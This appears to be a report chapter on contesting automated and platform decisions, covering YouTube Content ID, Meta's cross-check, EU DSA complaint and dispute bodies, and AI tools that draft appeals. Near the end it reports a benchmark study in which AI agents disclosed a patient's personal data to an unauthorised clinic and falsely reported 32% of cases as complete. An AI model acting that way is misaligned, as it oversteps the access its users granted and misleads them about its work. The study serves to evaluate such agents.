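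The Platform Work Directive of 2024 should also give platform workers in the EU stronger protection. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. If national authorities enforce them, a driver like the one with the 4.94 rating would get a reply within two weeks instead of facing six months of emails. In 2023 James Farrar, the ADCU's general secretary, predicted that the directive would be a "paper tiger" without serious enforcement.

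## Users contesting decisions by online platforms

The Uber drivers went to court partly to find out whether anyone had looked at their cases. Social media users rarely go to court, because a deleted post is seldom worth a lawsuit and platforms make far more decisions than any court could hear. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the Oversight Board, a body it created and funds to review its moderation, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. Even if 99% of these were right, a million a day would be wrong. Meta's staff could not reconsider them all, and a record label, a head of state and an ordinary user have very different chances of having a decision reviewed.

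### Copyright claims on YouTube

Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos. A rights holder, such as a record label or film studio, gives YouTube a reference copy of each work. Software compares every upload with these copies and automatically places a claim on any video that matches. Depending on the rights holder's instructions, the claim blocks the video, collects statistics on its viewers, or diverts its advertising revenue to the rights holder. In 2025 rights holders chose to take the revenue for more than 90% of claims.

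YouTube gives Content ID, its automated copyright-matching tool, only to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of original work that users often upload. YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* for 2022 lists a dedicated team with expert knowledge among the resources needed to use Content ID. A singer whose songs are seldom copied must report copies through a web form open to everyone or qualify for a simpler matching tool.

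Only 4,454 rights holders used Content ID in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. They made 2.5 billion claims, 14% more than in 2024 and an average of about 560,000 each. These claims made up 99.5% of all copyright actions on YouTube. The other 0.5% came from the 295,531 people and companies who used the web form and the 173,338 who used the simpler tool.

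Suppose a piano teacher uploads her own recording of a Chopin waltz to YouTube, and the Content ID software mistakes it for a label's version. The label starts collecting the video's advertising revenue, although nobody there has listened to it. She can dispute the claim, but the label decides the dispute. YouTube explains in *Dispute a Content ID claim* that it does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine whether a copyright exception applies.

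| Stage | Who decides | Time to respond | What the uploader risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The rights holder | 30 days | Removal of the video and a copyright strike |
| Appeal | The rights holder | 7 days | Removal of the video and a copyright strike |
| Counter notification | The rights holder must sue or let the video return | 10 US business days | A lawsuit |

The main risk is a copyright strike. At either of the first two stages, the label can respond with a formal removal request. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a strike, and it can remove a channel that collects three, according to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*. A dispute over a few dollars of advertising revenue can therefore put all the teacher's videos at risk.

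To get the video back, she can file a counter notification. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* requires her full legal name, address and telephone number, and YouTube sends the notice to the label. She must swear under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court even if she lives outside the US. An uploader who can afford a lawyer can more easily keep her details private, because the lawyer can file for her.

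Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025, or 0.51% of all claims, and won 67% of those disputes, so about one claim in 290 ended in the uploader's favour. Uploaders who appealed after a rejection won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the final stage, compared with roughly 4.2 million rejected disputes, and rights holders sued in fewer than 1% of them. Uploaders who persist to the end therefore nearly always get their videos back, but they are probably the ones most certain of their rights.

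Google's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 explains that uploaders won disputes because the rights holder released the claim or did not reply in time, so the win rate does not measure how often an independent reviewer found a claim to be wrong. A label that makes half a million claims a year may let a dispute lapse because defending it is not worth an employee's time. Unlike the insurers and government departments in the earlier cases, the label can also give up without affecting its next claim, because the software will keep matching the same reference file.

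YouTube pointed out in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* that uploaders rarely dispute claims. The EFF, an American digital rights group, responded to the company's 2021 figures by arguing that users have neither the time nor the money to lobby for improvements, and no comparable site to move to. How much an uploader stands to lose probably matters too. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through the web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. A removal takes the video offline, whereas most Content ID claims only redirect revenue that many uploaders never earned. The web form also attracts more abuse, and YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of requests made through it to be probable false claims of ownership.

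An independent audit suggests that many errors go uncontested. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos privately and checked which ones Content ID claimed. It missed 45% of the videos it should have flagged and flagged 45% of those it should have left alone. They attribute the wrongly flagged videos to "copyright trolls", people who exploit the system with illegitimate claims. Both rates depend on which videos the researchers uploaded, so they do not mean that 45% of the 2.5 billion claims were wrong. But if even 5% were wrong, uploaders' 8.7 million wins would have corrected at most 7% of the errors.

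Bechtold and colleagues also found that the system protected major labels' music better than independent labels', which they attribute more to YouTube's access rules than to its matching software. An independent label can therefore lose out because the software misses copies of its songs, and the label receives no notice of these misses that it could contest.

### Meta's extra review for prominent accounts

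Some of Meta's users have less need to appeal, because the company's cross-check programme reviews their posts again before removing them. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed details of the programme in 2021, and Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. Cross-check covered millions of accounts held by politicians, celebrities and other high-profile users, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Meta could remove an ordinary user's post immediately if its systems found that the post broke the rules. A post by a user in the programme stayed online while staff checked it, and posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down received billions of views.

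Meta described cross-check as a second layer of review to prevent mistaken removals. In its December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board concluded that the programme served business concerns more directly than the human rights commitments Meta cited for it. Reviews took more than five days on average. Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but journalists and civil society organisations had no clear route onto the lists. Meta had also not tracked whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate.

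Listed users also received better review because their posts reached staff who could consider context and exceptions to the rules, while ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach them. Unlike Galanter's repeat players, a celebrity on a cross-check list had an advantage without ever entering a dispute.

Meta accepted most of the Board's recommendations at least in part. In April 2024 it renamed one part of the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. Who belongs in cross-check was still in dispute in October 2026. That month the Board criticised Meta for removing an Instagram account linked to the American "No Kings" protest movement and for restricting advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election campaign. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the Board asked why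 the accounts were not in cross-check. The Board had long wanted the programme to protect political speech as well as commercial partners.

People outside the programme can lose an entire account. In June 2026 the Board raised due process concerns about how Meta handles bans (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). On 2 December it took up another case, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board, 2026, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*). The Board will never choose most banned users' cases, but banned users in the EU have two further rights.

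### Complaints to the platform under Article 20

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user its reasons. Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform may use software to help with complaints, but Article 20(6) prohibits it from deciding them by software alone.

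The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions in this way and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million, or about 30% (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). Users probably contest only a small share of decisions. The eight largest social media platforms alone recorded 630 million moderation decisions in the second half of 2025. If that half-year was typical, users contested less than 7% of those platforms' decisions over two years, because the 165 million also includes complaints against other platforms.

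The 630 million figure comes from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which found problems with consistency and completeness in all eight platforms' reports. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Platforms' figures on their own moderation therefore need some caution.

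Successful complaints do give a minimum number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, express this as an inequality. Let *R* be the number of removals that a platform reverses on appeal, and *F* the number of removals that were wrong by its own rules. Let *ε* be the share of reversals that do not concede an error, for instance because the user supplied new evidence or the platform acted out of goodwill. Then

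- *F* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*

Applying this to all 50 million reversals, with *ε* at one fifth, gives at least 40 million wrong decisions. Uncontested errors can only raise the true number, so the inequality holds even though the people who complain are unrepresentative.

Outsiders can use the same inequality to test a company's promised error rate. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be errors, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. It has missed its target unless it made more than 36% of the reversals for reasons other than error. But the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to announce a target in advance, so outsiders usually have nothing to compare the reversals with.

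The German nonprofit HateAid, which supports people who face online abuse, has lawyers, but its internal complaints succeeded less often than the 30% average. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it tested the procedures with 301 posts that its lawyers considered very probably illegal, each checked by two people. It filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to outside bodies. After using every available route, it got only 57% of the reported content removed. Its internal complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, figures that a member of the European Parliament put to the Commission (Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*).

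HateAid's results differ from the Commission's partly because they concern different cases. The 165 million decisions include obvious mistakes, such as Meta labelling a photograph of onions as sexual content. HateAid complained only about posts that platforms had decided to leave up, and reviewing those requires a legal judgement. Its sample is also small, so the fall between the two years could be partly due to which cases it happened to file.

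### Outside dispute bodies under Article 21

A user who disagrees with the platform's answer can go to court or to a dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays the dispute body's fee, and the user pays nothing or a small charge. The body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision does not bind the platform, which is only required to engage with the process in good faith.

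Very few complaints reach this stage. The Commission counted just over 1,800 outside cases in the first half of 2025, and the dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. If a quarter of the 165 million complaints fell in that half-year, about one in 16,000 unsuccessful complaints led to an outside case. Platforms must tell users about the dispute bodies, but Thomas Hughes, who runs one of them, says platforms do not do enough (Jahangir, 2025, *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*). He thinks the quality of this information is the main reason some platforms generate so few disputes.

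Hughes's organisation, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, handles disputes over decisions by Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It checks whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, taking human rights into account. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and it decided 10,285, taking 65 days on average.

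In 2,907 cases, the platform supplied the content or the Centre could view it, and reviewers overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. In the other 7,378, the platform sent nothing and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Users won 88% of cases overall, but a default decision shows only that the platform did not cooperate.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Default decisions | Decisions on the merits | Overturned on the merits |
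|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,100 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Content the platform removed | About 2,000 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | Over 5,000 | About 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |

The number of defaults for suspended accounts is the total minus the other two figures. The 35% for those accounts is hard to interpret because platforms sent content in fewer than 3% of cases, and these may have been the ones they could most easily defend. All the figures are also subject to a selection effect, since users had already complained to the platform and chosen to continue.

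A default decision can be of little use. A suspended user wins without anyone examining whether she broke the rules, and the platform need not restore her account. Appeals Centre Europe reports that frustrated users write to it every week.

### Organisations and individuals at the dispute bodies

Individuals bring most of the disputes over suspended accounts. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) reports that two-thirds of eligible disputes from individuals concerned suspensions. Together with the Centre's totals, this implies that individuals brought roughly 8,000 of the 12,400 eligible disputes and organisations about 4,000.

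Organisations were much more likely to get a decision on the merits, mainly because they complained about different things. Someone who disputes a post that is still online can send a link, and the Centre can use it to review the post if the platform does not respond within 30 days. A suspended user has no working link to send because the platform has hidden the account, so the platform holds the evidence, as Uber did when the Kraków team reviewed its drivers.

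Three organisations that campaign against hate speech obtained more than 1,000 decisions on the merits, close to half of all such decisions about content that platforms had left up, and won 68% of their cases. The Slovak association digiQ won 84%, Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium 67%, and the Polish association "NEVER AGAIN" 64%. All three could also use their results to show regulators a pattern, which a user with one complaint could not do. In March 2026 another nonprofit, Vigilia Tech, brought cases over hundreds of racist comments about footballers after a single Champions League match, and it had won all 20 cases decided so far.

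Users in France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Germany filed the most eligible disputes. Belgium, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia had the most relative to population. In a small country, one organisation that files many disputes could account for much of this, since digiQ is Slovak and Media Diversity Institute Global is based in Belgium. The Centre does not publish win rates by country. It accepts content in most EU languages, but users have to fill in its forms in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish, so a Lithuanian or Slovak user must write in a foreign language.

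Language may also affect the first decision. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that had not been assessed at all. digiQ's 84% win rate is consistent with filters working less well in smaller languages, but digiQ may have chosen clearer cases than the Polish group.

### How many decisions the platforms carry out

Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases among the three organisations' 1,000 in which a platform carried out the Centre's decision. In the rest, the platforms rejected the decision or did not reply, and most of the posts remained online. Winning can still help, as it did for a Czech photographer who disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude whose nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026, about three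 months after the complaint.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has better data because it routinely asks platforms what they did. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports its 2025 results. User Rights staff wrote the article with employees of Tremau, a company that sells moderation software. User Rights received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, a figure that includes wins by default, and in 72.1% of cases that received a substantive legal review.

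User Rights reports that platforms ended up treating content as it recommended in 64.9% of cases, including those where it agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. The share of complainants who got what they asked for was 69% at TikTok and 53% at LinkedIn, but below 7% at Meta's platforms. A user with a good case therefore has a much better chance of a remedy on TikTok than on Instagram, whatever her skill or persistence.

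Platforms can also reverse a decision after seeing the complainant's explanation, which settles the dispute before an outsider has to rule on it. This happened in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, though the share was more than half at one platform and only about 2% at another.

### The platforms' objections

According to SpaceDaily, Appeals Centre Europe reported in 2025 that YouTube had sent it no content, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. YouTube replied that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data and that it had its own appeals system, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. Hughes called the reply disingenuous, saying the Centre complied with data protection law and had signed agreements with Meta, TikTok and Pinterest much faster. YouTube has since signed an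 agreement and sent its first content, which weakens its objection but does not settle whether the earlier safeguards were adequate.

The platforms also dispute what Article 21 covers. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the DSA. In some suspension cases, platforms have argued that Article 21 does not cover accounts that repeatedly shared possibly harmful material, but the Centre rejects this reading. In other cases, platforms say they cannot find the content, even when the user has supplied the details they agreed to accept. Eder and colleagues concede that some platforms' internal systems make it hard to trace a decision from start to finish.

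These objections apply mostly to the default decisions and do little to explain why the platforms lost 59% of the cases in which the Centre saw the content and applied the platforms' own rules. The dispute bodies have an interest in presenting their work as necessary, because platforms pay them to handle disputes. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that finances the Oversight Board, which Meta funds. Other evidence supports the complaint about poor cooperation. Austria's dispute body reported that a complicated sign-up process for platforms hindered about 44% of its admissible cases. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which enforces the DSA there, made inadequate internal complaint systems a main subject of its 2025 investigations.

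### Trusted flaggers

Under Article 22, national regulators can accredit organisations as trusted flaggers. Platforms must deal with their reports of illegal content before those of ordinary users. A flagger must show expertise in a particular area, such as consumer fraud or online abuse, and must show that it is independent of the platforms. In late 2025, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin interviewed eight people from seven of the 46 organisations that then had this status (*There is literally zero funding*, 2026).

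One organisation spent more than 200 hours over six or seven months on the paperwork to become a trusted flagger. The status brings no money, so staff usually do the work on top of their other duties. An interviewee described finding a violation, saving the evidence, writing a report, splitting it into as many as 60 parts, submitting them, and recording the time of each confirmation and removal.

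Some of that work comes from the platforms' procedures. Meta used to take reports by email but now accepts 20 links at a time. Another flagger said that a platform sent her a link that worked for one hour and accepted ten addresses, and that she then had to request a new link. Some platforms asked for the same information again and then stopped replying. One interviewee suspected that platforms made the process difficult because removals cost them revenue, but Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview the platforms and could not test this.

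Content ID gives rights holders much more help than trusted flaggers get. Software searches every upload on YouTube for a label's songs and acts on the matches without waiting for a report, whereas a trusted flagger has to find illegal posts and submit them in batches. Rights holders and trusted flaggers are both repeat players in Galanter's sense, but the flaggers, like the hospitals that treated poorer patients, benefit less from their experience. Platforms may also disagree with them despite their status. A flagger working on intellectual property reported a very high success rate but thought political content would be harder, because it is often less clear whether it is illegal.

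People whose posts these organisations report can also use the DSA. One interviewee said that platforms had taken down some large pages three times and restored them again, and that the organisation had to spend more time on them after each return. Article 20 doesn't distinguish between a user who was wrongly removed and one who knows how to exploit the procedure, and the latter may have more experience with complaints.

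Nobody can yet calculate how often trusted flaggers succeed. One organisation had submitted dozens of reports, but perhaps fewer than ten appeared in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Some interviewees thought that platforms attributed these removals to breaches of their own terms, leaving no record of the flagger's role. The experience of the seven organisations interviewed may not be typical, because they answered a single email invitation and had held the status only briefly. Several now use software to scan platforms for suspicious posts, but staff must still check the results before sending a report.

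## Software that writes appeals

Some trusted flaggers use software to look for posts to report, and patients, dismissed workers and bank customers now use it to write their complaints. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can turn a refusal letter and a few facts into a formal appeal within minutes, often for free. How much this helps the people who have contested decisions least depends on what was stopping them.

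### From denial letter to appeal

Several tools specialise in health insurance appeals. Fight Health Insurance, which started in 2023, is free for patients, and its software was trained on databases of appeals and medical review decisions, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Claimable, which charges $50 a case and covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments, and the nonprofit Counterforce Health, which is free.

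Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a patient's MRI scan because she has not had an X-ray first. The software reads the refusal letter and picks out the insurer's reason and the deadline for appealing. It then searches for the relevant terms of her plan, medical evidence that she needs the scan, and past rulings on similar refusals. Unell (2026) explains in *AI Denials & AI Appeals* that if a California regulator has overturned such a refusal, the software can reuse the regulator's wording. Finally, it drafts an appeal that answers the insurer's reason point by point.

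Current tools produce documents, but the patient or her doctor must still submit them, according to a guide by the caregiving company CareYaya. The guide recommends having a doctor sign the letter, sending it by certified mail as well as uploading it online to prove the date, and filing a complaint with the state insurance department on day 31.

| Step | What the software can do | What the patient must do |
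|---|---|---|
| Learn of the decision | Nothing | Receive and open the letter |
| Recognise a possible error | Explain the reason and assess her chances | Suspect an error and ask |
| Gather evidence | Find plan terms, studies and past rulings | Obtain her medical records and a doctor's signature |
| File in time | Draft the letter and work out the deadline | Check the letter and send it |
| Persist | Draft the next letter | Chase the insurer and decide whether to go on |

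Software can reuse past rulings only if someone publishes them. The Australian tribunal did not publish its early rulings against Robodebt, so no appeal tool could have shown later recipients the argument that had already won.

### Success rates and error rates

Claimable says about three in four of its users get their denials reversed, and CareYaya reports a rate above 70% for Counterforce in early testing. Neither figure shows how much the software helped. Overall, just over a third of marketplace appeals and over 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, so a 75% rate could be impressive or ordinary, depending on the users' plans. A company that chooses which treatments its software handles can also choose those with the strongest cases.

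DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The case concerned advertising and did not establish how often the company's letters worked.

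Independent researchers have tested the quality of the letters, but not whether insurers accept them. McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026), in *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, had four models write appeals against a simulated refusal of a radiology procedure. Radiologists flagged invented material in 16 of 48 assessments. The offline models fabricated 80% of their references, while ChatGPT-4o, which worked online, fabricated 29%. The radiologists still thought they could correct most letters in under ten minutes.

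Those models are now old, and a newer one did much better. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write 29 requests for kidney treatments in September 2025. Only one contained a false statement, and 27 cited valid sources. Six had errors in the diagnosis codes, mostly because the model confused neighbouring stages of kidney disease. Insurers' software often checks these codes, so a well-argued request could still fail because of a wrong code.

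A specialist can spot such mistakes more easily than a patient. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested how ordinary users cope with wrong advice when they report illegal posts under the EU's Digital Services Act. Reporting comes before contesting, but both require matching facts to a legal rule. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, looked through a mock social media feed and chose the German law that each illegal post broke. One group had no AI help, another saw a single recommended law with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws.

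When the AI was right, 87% of people who saw a single recommendation chose the correct law, compared with 82% of those who saw arguments on both sides, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, 46% of the first group and 74% of the second chose correctly. Weighing the arguments took about half a minute longer. Neither kind of help improved the reasons participants wrote in their own words. A tool that produces a finished letter resembles the single recommendation, so its users may struggle to catch a plausible mistake.

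Errors can also prevent an appeal. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) finds that many tools lack access to authoritative coverage rules, and warns that a model could wrongly convince a patient that she can't win. She would then never file, and nobody would notice the mistake.

### Whether better writing wins

The best independent evidence on whether this software helps people succeed comes from complaints about financial firms, which cover many kinds of dispute besides automated decisions. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran 1.13 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through a program that detects AI-written text. The share that was very probably AI-written rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024. Firms offered money or some other remedy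 for 49.3% of the complaints that were very probably AI-written, compared with 39.9% of those that people had probably written themselves.

Part of this gap could arise because people who use AI differ in other ways from those who don't. Shin and colleagues used two facts about each complainant's zip code that predict AI use: how many homes have internet access, and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. If these facts affect the result only through AI use, they work somewhat like a lottery that gives some people the software. On that assumption, AI raised the chance of a remedy by 6.9 percentage points. Neither fact predicted remedies before ChatGPT existed, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

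They also ran three experiments with 1,010 participants, who read real complaints and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints without changing the facts. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale in two experiments, and 0.17 points higher in the third, where both versions were equally long. Length may therefore explain some of the advantage. Many participants had worked in finance, but they were not spending a firm's money.

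AI drafting seems to help less in court. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million filings in US federal courts and found that complaints by self-represented people with signs of AI drafting contained more citations but won no more often. Judges were more likely to dismiss them, and did so earlier. Clear writing may sway an employee handling many similar complaints, but a judge has to decide whether the law supports the claim. First-time filers also wrote a disproportionate share of these complaints, and some may have had weak cases they would not have brought without the software.

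### Why cheap drafting might narrow the gap

Shin and colleagues argue that language models can act as an equaliser. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. The work of writing stops many disadvantaged people from contesting decisions, or makes them lose.
2. Software does that work well enough at almost no cost.
3. Disadvantaged people use the software at least as much as others, or gain more from it.
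4. Decision-makers respond to the better appeals, and go on doing so when many more arrive.

Even if all four hold, a higher win rate alone would not narrow the gap. In the earlier example of two invented groups, A contests 60 of its 100 wrong decisions and B only 20. Software that added seven percentage points to both win rates would bring A about four more corrections and B only one or two. But if it led B's members to contest another 20 decisions and they won half, B would gain ten. Whether the software narrows the gap therefore depends largely on how it changes the contest rate, which the study of financial complaints could not measure because everyone in the data had already complained.

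Court filings suggest that more people are contesting decisions. From 2005 to 2022, the share of non-prisoner civil cases in the main US federal districts that involved self-represented people never exceeded 12.1%, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). The paper's counts imply a share of about 17% in 2025. The number of cases involving self-represented people has grown by 62% since 2019, while the number of other cases has fallen by 3%. The share rose most in suits that require a lot of drafting, which suggests that AI is a cause. With 62% more cases, self-represented people would win more cases in total unless their win rate fell by more than 38%.

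The evidence on who uses the software is encouraging but indirect. In Shin and colleagues' data, AI-written complaints at first spread fastest in areas where many residents spoke a language other than English at home, and by 2024 the differences between areas had mostly disappeared. Their estimates also suggest that people who used AI would have done worse than average without it. However, the language figures describe whole neighbourhoods, so the people using ChatGPT in a multilingual neighbourhood may be fluent English speakers, such as lawyers. Comparable figures on the income, education or language of insurance tool users are hard to find.

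### Hospitals and professionals use it too

Doctors and other providers increasingly use AI to prepare coverage requests and appeals, according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Fight Health Insurance makes its money by selling a professional version to medical practices, health systems and drugmakers. A patient starts with a denial letter and a login, while a billing office already has patients' records and can use such software on thousands of claims.

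This does not necessarily hurt patients, who often want the same denials reversed as their clinics do. Appeals have cost practices about half the revenue in dispute, so cheaper drafting could make it worthwhile to pursue a $100 claim that a clinic would otherwise bill to the patient. Clinics with few billing staff might gain the most, if they can afford the software and someone to run it. Property tax is different because one owner's reduction raises the other owners' bills, so if wealthier homeowners adopted appeal software first, the rest would pay more tax.

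Appeal tools can also give patients some of the advantages that Galanter saw in repeat players. A company that handles thousands of appeals can learn which arguments work against which insurer. Counterforce sends copies of its appeals to state regulators to alert them to patterns of denials, so each letter is useful to more than one patient.

AI can also make professional help worse. The chief operating officer of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints about financial firms, reports that paid representatives have sent AI-written replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision (Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*). Some of these representatives charge their clients significant fees.

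### How decision-makers respond to more appeals

The law professor Jennifer Oliva predicts an "AI arms race" in which insurers respond to better appeals by using more AI. Claimable's Bokhari replied that insurers started it, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. That is a reason to give patients the tools, but it doesn't show that their advantage will last. Good writing may also stop helping patients if every appeal is well written.

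The clearest evidence of a response so far comes from a public tribunal, Australia's Fair Work Commission. It hears claims from dismissed workers, mostly against decisions made by employers rather than computers. It received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). Its total workload has grown by over 70% in three years, which its president, Adam Hatcher, attributes mainly to AI. The statement lists other pressures, including a tight budget and a court ruling that led to about 1,400 extra preliminary decisions.

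About 40% of applicants surveyed for the Fair Work Commission had used generative AI. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* reports that the tools encouraged some applicants to exaggerate their chances. When Hatcher tested ChatGPT, it wrote an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement in under ten minutes. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that it also invented parts of the story and suggested how much compensation to expect.

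Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI for more than spelling and grammar must say so and explain how. They must also check, without using another AI tool, that every case and law they cite exists and supports their point. If they don't comply, the Commission can disregard the document, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case. The rule protects applicants from relying on invented cases, but the checking offsets some of the legal work the software saved, and a worker without a lawyer may not know how to check whether a ruling supports an argument. The Commission has published guidance with suggested prompts, and says that disclosing AI use will not affect how it judges a document's merits.

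The Commission also plans to replace paper forms for dismissal claims with an online portal, with exceptions for people who need them. A government bill introduced in June 2026 would let the Commission require people to get permission before filing again if it has dismissed an earlier claim of theirs as vexatious or hopeless. Other parts of the bill could help applicants. According to *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026), it would remove the need to prove a disputed dismissal before the parties can start conciliation. Commission staff are also testing early contact with both sides, often before the employer has replied.

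The main drawback of AI-assisted submissions to the Financial Ombudsman Service is that they slow decisions for everyone, including people who wrote their own complaints. Harris says that AI helps people with language or literacy barriers explain themselves, but that caseworkers spend significant time checking submissions that cite invented laws and decisions. In a small sample, up to a third of replies to the service's initial assessments appeared to rely heavily on AI. Harris does not yet consider this a major operational problem for the sector.

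### Knowing what to contest and whom to ask

Many patients in the Commonwealth Fund's survey never contested a denial because they doubted their rights or did not know whom to contact. A program that only writes letters can't help someone who never looks for it, but a general chatbot may reach people earlier. According to the Australian research, AI has its greatest influence before anyone files, when people are deciding whether to claim. It explains the procedure and assesses their prospects (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* attributes the low number of appeals partly to insurers' notices that patients can't understand, and patients could ask a chatbot to explain them.

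The next step is software that handles the whole case. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases based on real ones from Baba, the patient-advocacy company where they work. To succeed, an agent (a model that takes actions by itself) had to find out which organisation was responsible, obtain information and permission, and complete the forms.

Agents achieved everything the patient needed in 47% of 1,974 attempts, and in 34% they also followed all the rules. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 82%, but broke no rules in only 53%. When two weaker models were given a tested plan for each case, their rates of full success rose from 30% to 92% and from 44% to 97%. Working out whom to approach, and in what order, was therefore much harder for them than carrying out the plan. The study had no human comparison, so it does not show whether a patient's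 relative would have done better.

The agents made mistakes that a vulnerable patient might not notice. One agent, trying to get a man a mobility scooter, sent his date of birth and insurance number to a clinic he had never authorised. Of the final reports that clearly claimed a case was complete, 32% were false. A patient who trusted such a report could miss a deadline. But the agents cost far less than an hour of a human advocate's time, averaging between 20 cents and $5.46 per case, depending on the model.

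Neither a letter nor an agent can supply evidence that the other side withholds, such as Nebraska's scoring method or the list of trips that Uber considered fraudulent.

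## Procedures that depend less on the person contesting

Nicholas Bessey's guardian lost a challenge in Nebraska because she could not show how his corrected answers would change his funding. Stewart proposes a legal right to test how such corrections would change a decision, and starts by identifying five ways that contesting a decision fails. The table lists each one with Stewart's remedy and one of the cases above.

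| Failure | What the person lacks | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A reason | A duty to explain | Uber told drivers only of "fraudulent activities" |
| Explanation without evidence | A way to check the reason | A right to evidence | Bessey's guardian did not have the scoring method |
| Evidence without a forum | Somewhere to appeal | A compulsory appeal route | Australia's tribunal cannot review suspended jobseeker payments |
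| Forum without standards | Criteria that bind the reviewer | Published standards and precedents | Tribunal members disagreed about Robodebt's averaging |
| Standards without remedies | A correction after winning | A duty to correct | Platforms ignored the rulings of Appeals Centre Europe |

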